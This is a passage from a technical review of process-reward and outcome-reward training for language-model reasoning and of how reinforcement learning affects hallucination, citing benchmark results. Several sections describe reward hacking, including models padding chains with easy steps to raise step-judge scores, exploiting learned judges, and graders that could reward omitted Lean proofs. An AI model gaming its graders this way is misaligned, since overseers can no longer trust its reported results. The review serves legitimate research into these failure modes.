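| By imitating written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| From its own correct answers | Answer-trained judge | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| From attempts the answer-trained judge preferred | Answer-trained judge | 13.8% | 5.5% |
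| By imitation, then from attempts the answer-trained judge preferred | Answer-trained judge | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| By imitation, then from steps the step-trained judge preferred | Step-trained judge | 12.9% | 3.8% |

With majority voting, models trained on correct answers gave about as many wrong answers as models trained to imitate full solutions, but the first group reached the right answer through faulty reasoning almost twice as often. In one such case, a problem about someone who changes face masks on every outing, the model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the right total.

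More surprisingly, the judge trained only on final answers reduced unsound successes about as much as the judge trained on human step labels. Its ratings agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the judge learned to recognize good steps because that was easier than working out the answer. They warn that this may depend on the subject, because in simple arithmetic a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer.

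The error rates are also imprecise. The 3.4% would be 0% if only errors marked by both raters counted, and 6.8% if errors marked by either rater counted. On pre-algebra problems from another dataset, every version got 60% to 70% of the answers wrong, with no clear pattern by type of feedback, so the versions with better steps on familiar problems had no clear advantage.

In 2023 Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used the harder competition problems of the MATH dataset and collected 800,000 human labels of individual steps. A judge trained on these labels picked a correct solution for 78% of a representative sample of test problems, significantly more than a judge trained on final answers. They used the judge to choose among finished solutions, so it remained unclear whether a model could train against such a judge without learning to exploit its errors. It was also unclear who would pay for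 labels in other subjects.

Several later projects replaced human labelers with sampling. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes one of them, Math-Shepherd, which grades a step by having a model continue from it many times and counting how often the continuations reach the reference answer. These labels cost less than human ones, but they measure how useful a step is for reaching the answer, not whether the step is valid.

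### Matching the stored solution

If a dataset already contains worked solutions, a program can reward matching steps at almost no cost. Palandye and colleagues tested this in 2026 by training Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on GSM8K with GRPO. They kept everything constant except the reward, which was a mixture

$$R=\lambda R_{\text{process}}+(1-\lambda)R_{\text{outcome}}.$$

Only the matching steps count when $\lambda=1$, and only the final answer counts when $\lambda=0$. Accuracy was measured on the full test set of 1,319 questions, and the quality of the chains on 45 of them.

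| Reward | Correct final answers | Share of chains that were valid | Share of steps matching the stored solution | Deviation from the stored solution's length, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 33.13% | 0.56 | 0.79 | 3.00 |
| Outcome only | 53.75% | 0.40 | 0.77 | 3.64 |
| 0.9 process, 0.1 outcome | 61.10% | 0.60 | 0.84 | 3.49 |
| Process only | 63.73% | 0.22 | 0.64 | 6.49 |

The paper's abstract states that training on the process reward alone gave higher step validity and chain lengths closer to the stored solutions. This table contradicts both claims. The process-only model was the most accurate, but it wrote the fewest valid chains, and its chain lengths were the furthest from those of the stored solutions.

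Of the 45 chains, 10 were valid with the process reward, 18 with the outcome reward and 27 with the mixture of 0.9 process and 0.1 outcome. The difference between 10 and 18 could be chance, but the difference between 10 and 27 is too large for that. Every figure comes from a single training run, so another run might have given different results. This also applies to the mixture of 0.1 process and 0.9 outcome, which reached only 49.30% accuracy. Palandye and colleagues attribute that result to conflicting signals. The base model's 33.13% is a low starting point because the model answered without written reasoning, so part of every gain comes from writing steps.

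The process reward raises accuracy because the last calculation in a GSM8K solution normally gives the final answer, so the process reward already includes a share of the outcome reward. It also gives partial credit on questions where all five responses in a group fail, when the model would learn nothing from an outcome reward. One test question shows what the model can learn from this. It requires the perimeter of a 20-by-15-foot rectangle to find how much crepe paper to buy. The base model and the outcome-trained model multiplied the sides and answered 300 square feet. The two models trained mainly on matching steps doubled each side, added the results and got 70 feet.

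The same question shows how crediting steps separately can produce a bad solution. Suppose a chain calculates 40, 30 and 70 correctly, then adds that 20 × 15 = 300 and concludes that James needs 300 feet. Three of its four steps match, so it scores 0.75 under the process reward and 0 under the outcome reward. The process reward doesn't check whether the steps agree with each other or lead to one conclusion. If repeated matches count again, restating 40 and 30 would raise the score to five out of six. Palandye and colleagues penalized chains more than 1.5 times as long as the stored solution, but the process-only model still tended to repeat steps and drift from the problem before returning to it. GPT-4o, which labeled the errors, often found contradictions in that model's chains, while the outcome-trained model's errors were mostly bad derivations and arithmetic. The small outcome reward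 in the 0.9/0.1 mixture probably helped by tying the steps to a single answer.

The process-only model had the lowest share of matching steps, 0.64, although training rewarded almost exactly that measure. Its extra steps would lower the share, but the reward should have discouraged them. The paper does not explain this, which is another reason not to rely heavily on the results for 45 questions.

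Wang, Gao and Ke (2025), in *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards*, use stored solutions to give rewards that are harder to earn by padding. They hide formulas or steps in a solution and reward the model for restoring them, or shuffle the steps and reward it for recovering the order. The ordering reward counts only steps in exactly the right position, so a model that answers 2, 3, 4, 1 when the order is 1, 2, 3, 4 gets nothing, even though three of the steps are in sequence. They then train the model with ordinary RLVR on final answers. With two small models, this raised first-try accuracy by an average of 9.86% and Pass@8 by 4.00% over RLVR alone, both in relative terms. These gains are in final answers, so they do not establish that the reasoning chains became more valid.

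### Training against a judge of the reasoning

A judge that grades the reasoning does not have to rely on one stored solution. Mang and colleagues built such a judge to address the types of unsound reasoning they had identified behind correct answers, including "miracle steps", in which a correct result appears without justification.

The researchers first had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a rubric for each training problem. The rubrics target the types of flaw, for example by requiring the solution to check that a divisor is not zero, or to prove a rule instead of testing a few cases. They are meant to suit any valid method. Gemini then used the rubrics to score varied solutions from 0 to 10, and the researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base to reproduce those scores. The trained model, which they call a rubric reward model, reads a problem, its rubric and a solution, and writes an analysis before giving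 a score.

They compared the rubric reward model with two alternatives at detecting unsound successes, using F1 as the measure. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector finds most of the flawed solutions and raises few false alarms. The rubric reward model scored 0.693, compared with 0.549 for a model prompted with descriptions of the six flaws and 0.381 for an existing judge of individual steps. However, 17.6% of the solutions that the rubric reward model scored 10 out of 10 were unsound.

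For the main experiment, they trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base for 200 steps on the same 9,000 problems, one with an outcome reward and one with the rubric score. They measured Verified Pass@1024, which is CoT-Pass@K with Gemini judging the chains. On the 2024 AIME, it was 26.7% with the outcome reward and 62.6% with the rubric reward, and its gap from ordinary Pass@1024 narrowed from 31.2 points to 21.3. Across the four benchmarks, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 (71%) and neglected preconditions from 232 to 113. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer, more detailed solutions with more chances for error.

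This is a large improvement on the worst kind of flaw. However, Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the training scores and judged the final results, so some of the gain may come from learning to produce solutions that Gemini scores highly. A human check found no sign that Gemini's judgments were biased toward the rubric-trained model, which makes this less likely to explain the whole gain. The counts of miracle steps are probably better evidence than Verified Pass@1024, which a single wrongly approved solution can raise.

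It is also unclear how much the rubrics contributed. Mang and colleagues did not compare them with direct scoring by Gemini. They estimate that having Gemini score every step would take about 200 calls per problem, while writing a rubric takes one. They acknowledge that the judge stays fixed while the model improves, so it may score valid but unfamiliar reasoning too low. Scoring flawed reasoning too high is at least as worrying, because rubric-trained models in medicine learned to exploit their judges. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, that decline began only around step 240, and this training run ended before then.

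### When the judge becomes the target

Ye and colleagues found that rewarding steps can make a model less accurate. They used an existing judge to score each step, averaged the scores over the chain and added the average to the outcome reward. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained this way averaged 47.3% accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.9% for GRPO with the outcome reward alone. With Llama-3.2-3B, adding the step scores reduced accuracy from 23.6% to 15.7%. The Qwen model had learned to write long, repetitive chains, because each easy, correct step raised the average.

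*VeriGate* (2026) and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) both warn that a model can exploit a learned judge of steps, just as it can exploit a learned judge of answers. Such judges are also less reliable on unfamiliar material. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) recounts that Zheng and colleagues found that the step judges available in 2024 typically failed on problems harder than GSM8K and MATH, where they did worse than general models prompted to criticize each step. Training itself exposes the judge to unfamiliar material, because the model keeps producing new kinds of text.

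The alternative that Ye and colleagues propose is PROF, which uses the step judge to decide which responses to train on but leaves the reward alone:

1. The model writes more responses than it needs, such as 16 when the update will use 8.
2. A program separates the responses with correct answers from those with wrong ones.
3. The judge scores every step. Among the correct responses, PROF keeps those with the highest average, after a penalty for chains with only one step or far too many.
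4. Among the wrong responses, it keeps either a random selection or those with the lowest average.
5. The numbers kept from the two groups are as equal as possible, and GRPO then updates the model using only the outcome reward.

A padded chain gets no extra reward this way, though it may still be more likely to be selected. Accuracy rose to 51.7% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B when PROF also filtered the wrong responses, and to 25.4% for Llama when PROF selected the wrong responses at random. With a weaker judge of 1.5 billion parameters, Qwen still reached 51.0%. PROF needs extra sampling and scoring, but it also did better than GRPO when both had the same amount of compute.

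The reasoning improved less than these results suggest. In a test on the base model's correct responses, discarding the lower-scoring half removed 65.88% of those with flawed reasoning, compared with the 50% that discarding half at random would have removed. This lowers the flawed share from about 26% to 18%, so training still reinforces many correct answers reached through flawed reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found flaws in 6% of the trained PROF model's correct responses and 8% of the trained GRPO model's.

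The 8% bears on this report's main question because it comes from a model trained with an outcome reward alone. Claude had found flaws in 26% of the base model's correct responses, before any reinforcement learning. The comparison is rough, since the 26% comes from 2,000 sampled responses and the 8% from the test benchmarks, but the drop is much larger than any further improvement from PROF. It fits Wen and colleagues' finding that the share of sound reasoning chains rises during ordinary RLVR.

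*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trains a verifier alongside the model that writes the proofs, to try to keep the verifier accurate as the prover improves. DeepSeek alternates between improving the verifier, which looks for problems in a proof, and using it to reward the prover. The prover also earns reward for finding and fixing problems in its own proofs before submitting them. As the proofs get harder to check, DeepSeek uses more computation to check them and turns the results into new labels for training the verifier, without human annotators.

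The verifier can also correctly give a bad proof a low score but justify the score with an error that isn't there. DeepSeek therefore added a further check, called meta-verification, of whether the reported errors are real, and says this largely eliminated invented ones. The resulting model does well in competition mathematics. But language models supply the verdicts at every level, so an error shared by the prover, the verifier and the meta-verifier would go uncorrected.

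### Claims that a program can check

Some reasoning contains claims that a program can check by lookup or calculation, so no judge is needed. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this with chess, where an engine can check a claim about any position. They call the method verifiable process supervision.

They first trained models to imitate 10,000 artificial analyses in a fixed format. Each analysis lists three candidate moves, states what each captures, predicts how play would continue, gives the chance of winning, and then names the best move. Because every claim has a set place, a program can extract it and compare it with the engine's evaluation. During reinforcement learning, the total reward is

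$$R = R_{\text{form}} + R_{\text{acc}} + \lambda\sum_{k} w_k r_k,$$

where $R_{\text{form}}$ rewards the right layout, $R_{\text{acc}}$ the quality of the chosen move, and $r_k$ the accuracy of claims of type $k$. The weights $w_k$ change as the model learns. If $\mu_k$ is the model's recent average score on claims of type $k$, then $w_k$ is roughly proportional to $e^{(1-\mu_k)/T}$, where $T$ controls how sharply the weights differ. With $T=0.5$, a type of claim on which the model averages 0.4 gets 2.7 times the weight of one on which it averages 0.9. This stops the model from collecting all its credit on easy claims such as which piece a move captures.

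| Model | Training after imitation | Best move found | Average error in stated chance of winning | Chosen move is the one its own analysis rates highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 21.2% | 31.0 points | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Outcome reward | 53.4% | 45.2 points | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Outcome and process rewards | 53.6% | 21.8 points | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | None | 21.5% | 34.6 points | 97.8% |
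| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Outcome reward | 54.1% | 73.2 points | 31.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Outcome and process rewards | 54.5% | 28.6 points | 98.5% |

With the outcome reward alone, the models found the best move more than twice as often, but their written analysis got worse. The Llama model ended up choosing a move that contradicted its own analysis in nearly 70% of positions. Qwen also began to repeat candidates, and the number of different moves it considered fell from 2.20 to 1.65. The process reward reversed these problems in the analysis but hardly changed the quality of the moves. In this setting, a model evidently did not need a sound written analysis to find a good move.

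The pattern was similar on GSM8K with Qwen3-0.6B. Training with the outcome reward after imitation raised accuracy from 44.6% to 76.0%, but the share of answers that matched the chain's conclusion fell from 82.1% to 62.1%. Adding the process reward left accuracy almost unchanged at 76.3% and raised the share of consistent answers to 88.9%. The share of calculations that were correct rose from 63.8% to 65.8% with the outcome reward alone and to 90.5% with both rewards.

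These are among the clearest cases of outcome training making written reasoning worse, but the models had just learned an unfamiliar format by imitation, and the outcome reward did little to encourage filling it in carefully. A model that reasons in its own way might not deteriorate like this. The improvement under the process reward is also partly to be expected, because the evaluation measures much the same claims that the reward covers. In a separate comparison of equally accurate Qwen models, three language models rated the reasoning 3.42 out of 5 with process supervision and 2.58 with GRPO alone, though the GRPO model had not learned the tidy format.

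Checking whether a claim is true can also miss an invalid inference. In the first section's example about basketball and chess, the invalid step 80 + 60 = 140 would earn full credit because the calculation is correct.

### Proof checkers

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. Its small core program checks whether each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. In training, a model receives a formal statement and writes a proof. It gets a reward of 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 if not. This resembles an outcome reward, but it covers the entire argument because Lean rejects any proof with an invalid line.

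Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned in this way from millions of formal statements. In 2024, AlphaProof and a separate geometry system reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, after people translated the problems into Lean by hand. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, ByteDance's Seed-Prover and Harmonic's Aristotle followed in 2025 and also used Lean to check proofs.

If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, however persuasive or unpersuasive the writing is. But the statement may not express what someone meant. By default, Lean treats the numbers in 16/65 = 1/5 as natural numbers and rounds division down. Both sides become 0, so Lean accepts a proof of the equation even though it is false for ordinary fractions. A translator has to specify fractions to avoid this. A translator can also mistakenly include conditions that nothing can satisfy,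 from which any conclusion follows. Lean also has a placeholder for unfinished proofs that produces a warning instead of an error, so a grader that ignores warnings could reward a model for leaving the proof out. A grader can block the placeholder automatically, but finding a mistranslated statement requires a person or model that understands the original question.

An accepted proof also doesn't mean that the informal reasoning was sound. Many provers plan in ordinary language first, and Lean checks only the formal text that follows. A model could cross out the sixes in its chain of thought, then write a one-line proof that makes the computer do the division. Lean's check is therefore still an outcome reward for the chain of thought. It should favor sound planning more strongly than matching a final answer does, because unsound thinking rarely leads to a complete formal proof.

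*VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) applies formal checking to the chain of thought itself, and to subjects other than mathematics. A language model translates each step into logic, and a solver (a program that tests logical inferences) checks whether the step follows from the steps and premises so far. If the step neither follows from them nor contradicts them, the model looks for a missing premise in the question, the supplied document or common sense.

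In one of their examples, the question is whether Charlie, born in 2005 and living with a parent, qualifies for a benefit in 2023. One step in the chain is that Charlie is at most 18. This does not follow from the birth year alone, so the model adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. The solver then accepts the step, though it would not accept "at most 15" on the same premises. Another step needs the benefit's rules, which the model takes from the document.

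When Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the translation, 45.2% of chains passed for a set of logic puzzles, 25.3% for biomedical questions and 15.2% for tax law. Most failures occurred because the model found no adequate premise for a step. For the logic puzzles, 94.1% of the chains that passed had correct final answers, compared with 75.8% of all chains. The difference was much smaller for the biomedical questions, where the figures were 84.3% and 81.4%.

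Feng and colleagues also used the check for training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to imitate about 1,200 chains that passed, then used about 900 pairs to train it to prefer a passing chain over a failing one. The preference training raised the share of passing chains from 22.9% to 26.8% on biomedical questions and from 23.2% to 27.8% on logic puzzles, while accuracy barely changed. They also tried adding the check to an outcome reward in reinforcement learning, but that run lasted only four training steps, too few to be informative.

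A pass proves only that the translated steps follow from the translated premises. If the translation is wrong, the solver has checked a different argument. A convenient premise can also let a bad step pass, so the researchers had a language model review the premises. It rejected 7% to 16% of the common-sense premises, depending on the dataset. A model trained against this system for long might learn to write steps that elicit convenient premises.

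*LeanPRM*, from October 2026, uses the Lean proof checker only to label steps as training data for a verifier that reads proofs in ordinary language. These labels cost less than expert labels and are better grounded than labels from a model. Other researchers have taken a similar approach with different formal tools and tested whether the resulting verifiers transfer to natural language. Like any learned judge, though, such a verifier can make mistakes, and a prover optimized against it could exploit them.

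### Cost, coverage and loopholes

The choice among these methods depends mostly on the subject and on how hard the model will train against the grader.

| Grader | Main cost | What it can grade | How a model could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with stored steps | A worked solution for every question | Problems with standard intermediate results | Repeat matching calculations, or reach the right number by a bad operation |
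| Judge of steps or whole chains | Labels or rubrics, then a model's reading of every response | Any written reasoning, with varying accuracy | Pad the chain with easy steps, or imitate what the judge approves |
| Program that checks stated claims | A fixed format and a checker for each subject | Arithmetic, games and similar domains | Make true claims that do not support the conclusion |
| Translation into logic | Several model calls per step | The minority of chains that it can translate and ground | Rely on a mistranslation or a convenient premise |
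| Proof checker | A formal statement of every problem | Mathematics and software that someone has formalized | Prove a badly translated statement |

In mathematics, a developer can train on formal proofs for problems that have formal statements, and use a judge only to filter responses to the rest. Filtering is safer than using the judge's scores as the reward, but it has less effect on the reasoning. A direct process reward is best justified where a program can check the claims, as in chess, but even there it improved the analysis without improving the moves. Developers who care only about final answers therefore have limited reason to use one.

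Outside mathematics and games, a step can follow logically from a false premise. *PRO-Step* (2026) points out that research on step judges has focused on formal reasoning, but a model that answers from retrieved documents needs a judge that checks both the logic of each step and whether the evidence supports it.

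## Whether the stated facts become truer

Checking the logic of an argument does not catch a false premise, such as the claim that Einstein lived to 86. A model has to get its premises from the question, a document or what it learned in pre-training.

Mathematics problems usually state their own premises, and programming tasks come with a specification, so a model can earn full reward on thousands of them without recalling facts about people, places or dates. Reinforcement learning on these tasks can still affect the facts a model states, but only as a by-product, because the model uses the same weights to solve problems and to recall facts.

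Researchers have looked for that by-product with three kinds of comparison, which are easy to confuse:

- **One model before and after reinforcement learning.** Only the training differs.
- **One model with its reasoning switched on and off.** The weights stay the same, and only the writing of a chain of thought differs.
- **Different models, one that reasons and one that doesn't.** Much else differs too, and many of the reasoning models in these comparisons had no reinforcement learning of their own. Their developers trained them to imitate a stronger model's chains of thought, a method called distillation.

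### Different models

The claim that reasoning models hallucinate more rests largely on comparisons between different models. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) tested six pairs of models on three benchmarks. TruthfulQA measures whether a model repeats common human falsehoods, HalluQA is a Chinese test of hallucination, and HaluEval tests whether a model can tell which of two answers is correct. The reasoning models hallucinated more on all three.

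In four of the six pairs, however, the reasoning model was distilled. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 36.7% of the TruthfulQA questions truthfully, compared with 6.9% for a Qwen model of the same size distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On HaluEval, the distilled model was right only 11.6% of the time. Guessing should give about 50%, so many of its responses probably failed for reasons other than factual error, such as not containing a usable answer.

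The pair of large DeepSeek models is more informative. DeepSeek-R1 and the ordinary chat model DeepSeek-V3 both come from DeepSeek-V3-Base. Two other groups tested the pair. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in the Meta paper *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, split long answers into claims and checked each one against web search results. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, used the short factual questions of SimpleQA and TriviaQA.

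| Test | What the score counts | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Correct short answers | 23.8% | 28.5% | Yao and colleagues |
| TriviaQA | Correct short answers | 76.8% | 79.0% | Yao and colleagues |
| TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | 53.0% | 45.2% | Li and Ng |
| HaluEval | Correct choices between two answers | 70.6% | 51.8% | Li and Ng |
| HalluQA | Truthful answers | 59.1% | 51.1% | Li and Ng |
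| Six sets of long answers | Claims that the search results support | 55.0% | 44.7% | Chen and colleagues |

R1 therefore did better on the short questions and worse on everything else, partly because the tests measure different things. SimpleQA and TriviaQA accuracy measures how much a model can recall, but it scores a wrong answer the same as "I don't know", so a model that guesses more often can give more correct answers and more false ones. The long answers are scored on the share of a model's claims that are true. Writing more does not explain R1's lower score there, because R1 also made fewer supported claims per answer than V3 (27.0 against 30.7).

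Li and Ng read 200 HaluEval questions that V3 answered correctly and R1 did not, and traced most of R1's errors to incorrect reasoning steps. This shows how reasoning can lead a model to a wrong answer, but not how often it does, because they selected cases where R1 did worse. V3 was also trained further after its base stage, so comparing the two models can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

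### One model before and after

Yao and colleagues also compared three models trained with reinforcement learning, without a prior imitation stage, to their actual base models. Accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 45.4% to 15.5% for MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, from 54.5% to 34.4% for DeepMath-Zero, and from 64.1% to 58.5% for DAPO-Qwen-32B. On SimpleQA, accuracy fell for two of the three and rose slightly for DeepMath-Zero, from 5.3% to 5.9%.

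Wen and colleagues found that DAPO-Qwen-32B's reasoning chains on the AIME were sounder than its base model's. Training on mathematics therefore seems to have improved the model's mathematical reasoning but made it worse at trivia.

Not all of the lost accuracy consists of new false statements. Some responses repeated the same thought until they ran out of space and never gave an answer. The base models that Yao and colleagues checked did not do this, but it accounted for 14.7% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong answers on TriviaQA. That is about 10 in every 100 questions, so loops could explain up to half of its 20-point drop. In another 4.3% of wrong answers, the final answer did not match the chain of thought. An example from a distilled model is a question about who founded the Red Hot Peppers, where the chain settled on Freddie Keppard and the answer was Fred Hager. (The paper gives Keppard as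 the correct answer, but the founder was Jelly Roll Morton.)

Four models that had imitation training followed by reinforcement learning scored higher than their counterparts, by 0.6 to 4.7 points on SimpleQA and 2.2 to 4.0 on TriviaQA. Five models with imitation training alone scored lower on average across the two tests. Yao and colleagues conclude that a full training pipeline reduces hallucination and a partial one increases it.

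The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is thin. Of the four pairs, one is R1 and V3, one is Qwen3-32B with its reasoning on and off, and one compares a GLM model with a separately trained chat model. Only GLM-4-Z1-32B is compared with its own family's base model. It gained 0.6 and 2.7 points after both stages, and there is no way to tell which stage helped. The fully trained models also come from companies that may have used data on a wider range of subjects. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they used released models and trained none themselves. Hu and colleagues treat the question as unsettled and cite Li and Ng for the view that reinforcement learning often increases hallucination even after imitation training.

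Yao and colleagues also trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether it would answer correctly, and reported that partial training destroys this information. But nine of the ten probe accuracies they list are identical to the models' TriviaQA accuracies, so the probes add little independent evidence.

### Invented tools

A controlled experiment gives better evidence that training on mathematics can have side effects elsewhere. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) wrote questions that a model can answer only with a particular tool, such as "What is the current time in Park Forest Village?", and then withheld the tool. The model had no tools in one test and an irrelevant tool in the other, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The researchers counted a response as a hallucination if the model made up a tool and its output, or misused the irrelevant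 tool, instead of saying that it could not answer.

Yin and colleagues trained a model with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that involve no tools. As the model's accuracy in mathematics rose, its hallucination rate rose on both tests. They infer that rewarding confident chains of thought teaches a general habit of filling gaps with plausible content.

Their largest figures come from a different experiment, in which they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use tools. They trained a second version on the same data with the same reward, but it wrote no reasoning before calling a tool.

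| Model | Hallucination with no tools | Hallucination with an irrelevant tool | Reward on the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

Yin and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the reasoning, because nothing else differed between the two trained versions. But the version with reasoning also learned the task much better. If calling a tool was nearly always the right move in training, a model that learned the task better would also call tools more often when it shouldn't. The model had not simply become bad at following instructions, since its score on one test of this fell only from 62.4 to 59.8.

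They also found that the Qwen model distilled from R1 hallucinated on 74.3% of the questions with no tools, compared with 34.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Turning on Qwen3-8B's reasoning raised its rate with no tools only from 4.1% to 5.4%, about four more questions out of 296, but raised it from 36.2% to 56.8% when an irrelevant tool was present. Reasoning itself can therefore have a much smaller effect than a comparison between different models suggests.

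### A theory of why outcome rewards might cause hallucination

Li and Ng give three reasons why rewarding only the final answer could make a model hallucinate more. The first is that the updates are erratic. Suppose the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, and let $g$ be the update that a correct answer produces. In the simplest algorithm, a wrong answer produces no update, so the update has mean $pg$ and variance $p(1-p)\lVert g\rVert^2$. This variance is highest at $p=0.5$, although Li and Ng describe it as extremely high when $p$ is small. What does become large at small $p$ is the ratio of the variance to the square of the mean, $(1-p)/p$, which is 1 at $p=0.5$ and 99 at $p=0.01$. On hard questions, the model therefore learns from rare updates that are much larger than the average update.

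The second reason is that a model has to vary its responses to find the rewarded answers, and varied responses include more falsehoods. The third is that a model can get stuck on a wrong answer. If it always gives that answer, it always scores 0, and the algorithm has nothing to reinforce.

The third point also holds for GRPO, but it explains only why training would leave a false answer in place, not why it would create new ones. The second conflicts with Hu and colleagues' report that, in several studies, basic reinforcement learning tends to make responses less varied. All three arguments also concern the questions in the training set, whereas the losses on TriviaQA followed training on other subjects. A simpler explanation is that most facts don't affect the reward, so it does nothing to preserve them when the weights change.

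### What switching on the reasoning does

Once a model is trained, reasoning usually helps it recall facts. In *Thinking to Recall* (2026), Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B on questions that need one fact and no derivation. All three did better with reasoning on, and the gap often widened with more tries, up to 100 per question. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that thinking raised Gemini-3-Pro's recall of rare facts by 20.1 points and of popular facts by 11.3.

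Reasoning can help a model answer even questions that leave nothing to work out, such as "What is the name of the 10th King of Nepal?" Gekhman and colleagues found two mechanisms, one of which is extra computation. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's chain of thought with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on a second dataset. Ordinary reasoning gave 27.9% and 56.9%, so the meaningless text accounted for most of the gain when the model had a single try at each question. Writing the phrase once helped less, which suggests that the length mattered. On SimpleQA, the benefit peaked at about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

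The other mechanism is that stating related facts helps the model recall the answer. The model named the wrong king when it answered without reasoning, but when it reasoned, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one, Birendra. The researchers then gave it the facts from that chain, except any that gave away the answer, and it answered correctly with its reasoning off. Meaningless text of the same length did not have that effect.

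However, the recalled facts can be false. The researchers extracted the factual statements from 100 chains per question and checked each with a model that could search the web. On SimpleQA, 41.4% of the chains with only true facts ended in a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On the second dataset, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions produce both false facts and wrong answers, which exaggerates these gaps. Comparisons within each question still favored the chains with true facts, but by much less. Some of that remaining difference may be an artifact, because the researchers measured it by the slope of a fitted line, which random error flattens.

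Reasoning can also make a model get questions wrong that it would otherwise answer correctly. In *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran five sizes of Qwen3 on TriviaQA with thinking on and off.

| Qwen3 size | Wrong without thinking, right with it | Right without thinking, wrong with it | Share of the originally right answers lost |
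|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 12.32% | 5.38% | 22% |
| 4B | 12.15% | 5.83% | 15% |
| 8B | 11.74% | 7.50% | 14% |
| 14B | 10.45% | 6.75% | 11% |
| 32B | 10.22% | 6.27% | 10% |

Thinking helped on balance at every model size, but even the largest model, when thinking, got wrong about a tenth of the questions it had answered correctly without thinking. One model correctly answered "Australia" when asked who administers Christmas Island, but with thinking it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom. The reasoning behind such reversals often contained phrases such as "Hmm, not sure". Some of the reversals probably have nothing to do with thinking, because these models choose their words partly at random and can give different answers when run twice in the same mode.

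### Facts about a small, fully known world

Benchmarks of real-world facts depend on someone's reference answers. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using questions about small worlds that a program controls, so the program can determine every true answer. The three worlds are a grid of rooms with doors, fire and flooding; chess; and a record of commands typed into a computer. All the facts are in the text given to the model or follow from it, so these tests measure how well a model reads and tracks a situation rather than what it remembers.

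In the grid world, thinking reduced errors about what the model could directly observe, from 3.7% to 1.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 2.8% to 1.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But with thinking, errors about causes and effects, such as which tiles will be passable after the water spreads, rose from 20.1% to 25.2% for Opus and from 19.7% to 24.0% for Sonnet. Liu and colleagues suggest that a question about the future gives the model more chances to make up a plausible intermediate state.

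Thinking did not do the same harm in the other two worlds. In chess, it cut the overall error rate from 39.7% to 19.8% for Sonnet and from 48.3% to 0.3% for GPT-5.5, and errors about the consequences of moves also fell slightly for both Claude models. On the computer records, Sonnet's accuracy rose from 79.2% without thinking to 86.2% with the most thinking, with gains on every type of question. The rise in causal errors therefore looks specific to the grid world, where some levels also contain notice boards with misleading text. In most settings, reasoning seems to reduce factual errors in recent large models, though it can introduce new ones.

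### Rewarding answers for being true

The simplest way to reward facts directly is to train on factual questions that have reference answers. Wang and colleagues did this with GRPO on TriviaQA, using a language model to compare each response to the reference. Average accuracy over six benchmarks rose only from 22.8% to 23.3% for Qwen3-4B and from 27.6% to 27.9% for Qwen3-8B. Rewarding correct answers can reinforce facts that the model sometimes recalls but can't supply facts it never learned.

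The paper's own method did better, reaching 25.5% and 29.6%. It compares six responses with thinking and two direct answers in the same group, to discourage thinking that does worse than a direct answer. If both direct answers are correct but only three of the six thinking responses are, a wrong response gets an advantage of about −1.29 and a correct one about +0.77, instead of the −1 and +1 they would get in a group of those six alone. It isn't clear that this explains the gain. Lowering every thinking response's advantage by the same amount should cancel out on average, because the probabilities of all possible responses must still add up to 1. The choice of questions clearly mattered, since the method gave almost no benefit on a random selection.

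Long answers need a different reward because there is no single reference answer to match. Chen and colleagues used VeriScore, which extracts each checkable claim from an answer, searches the web for evidence and has a language model judge whether the evidence supports the claim. They cut the time to score one answer from about two minutes to under five seconds, which made VeriScore practical as a training reward.

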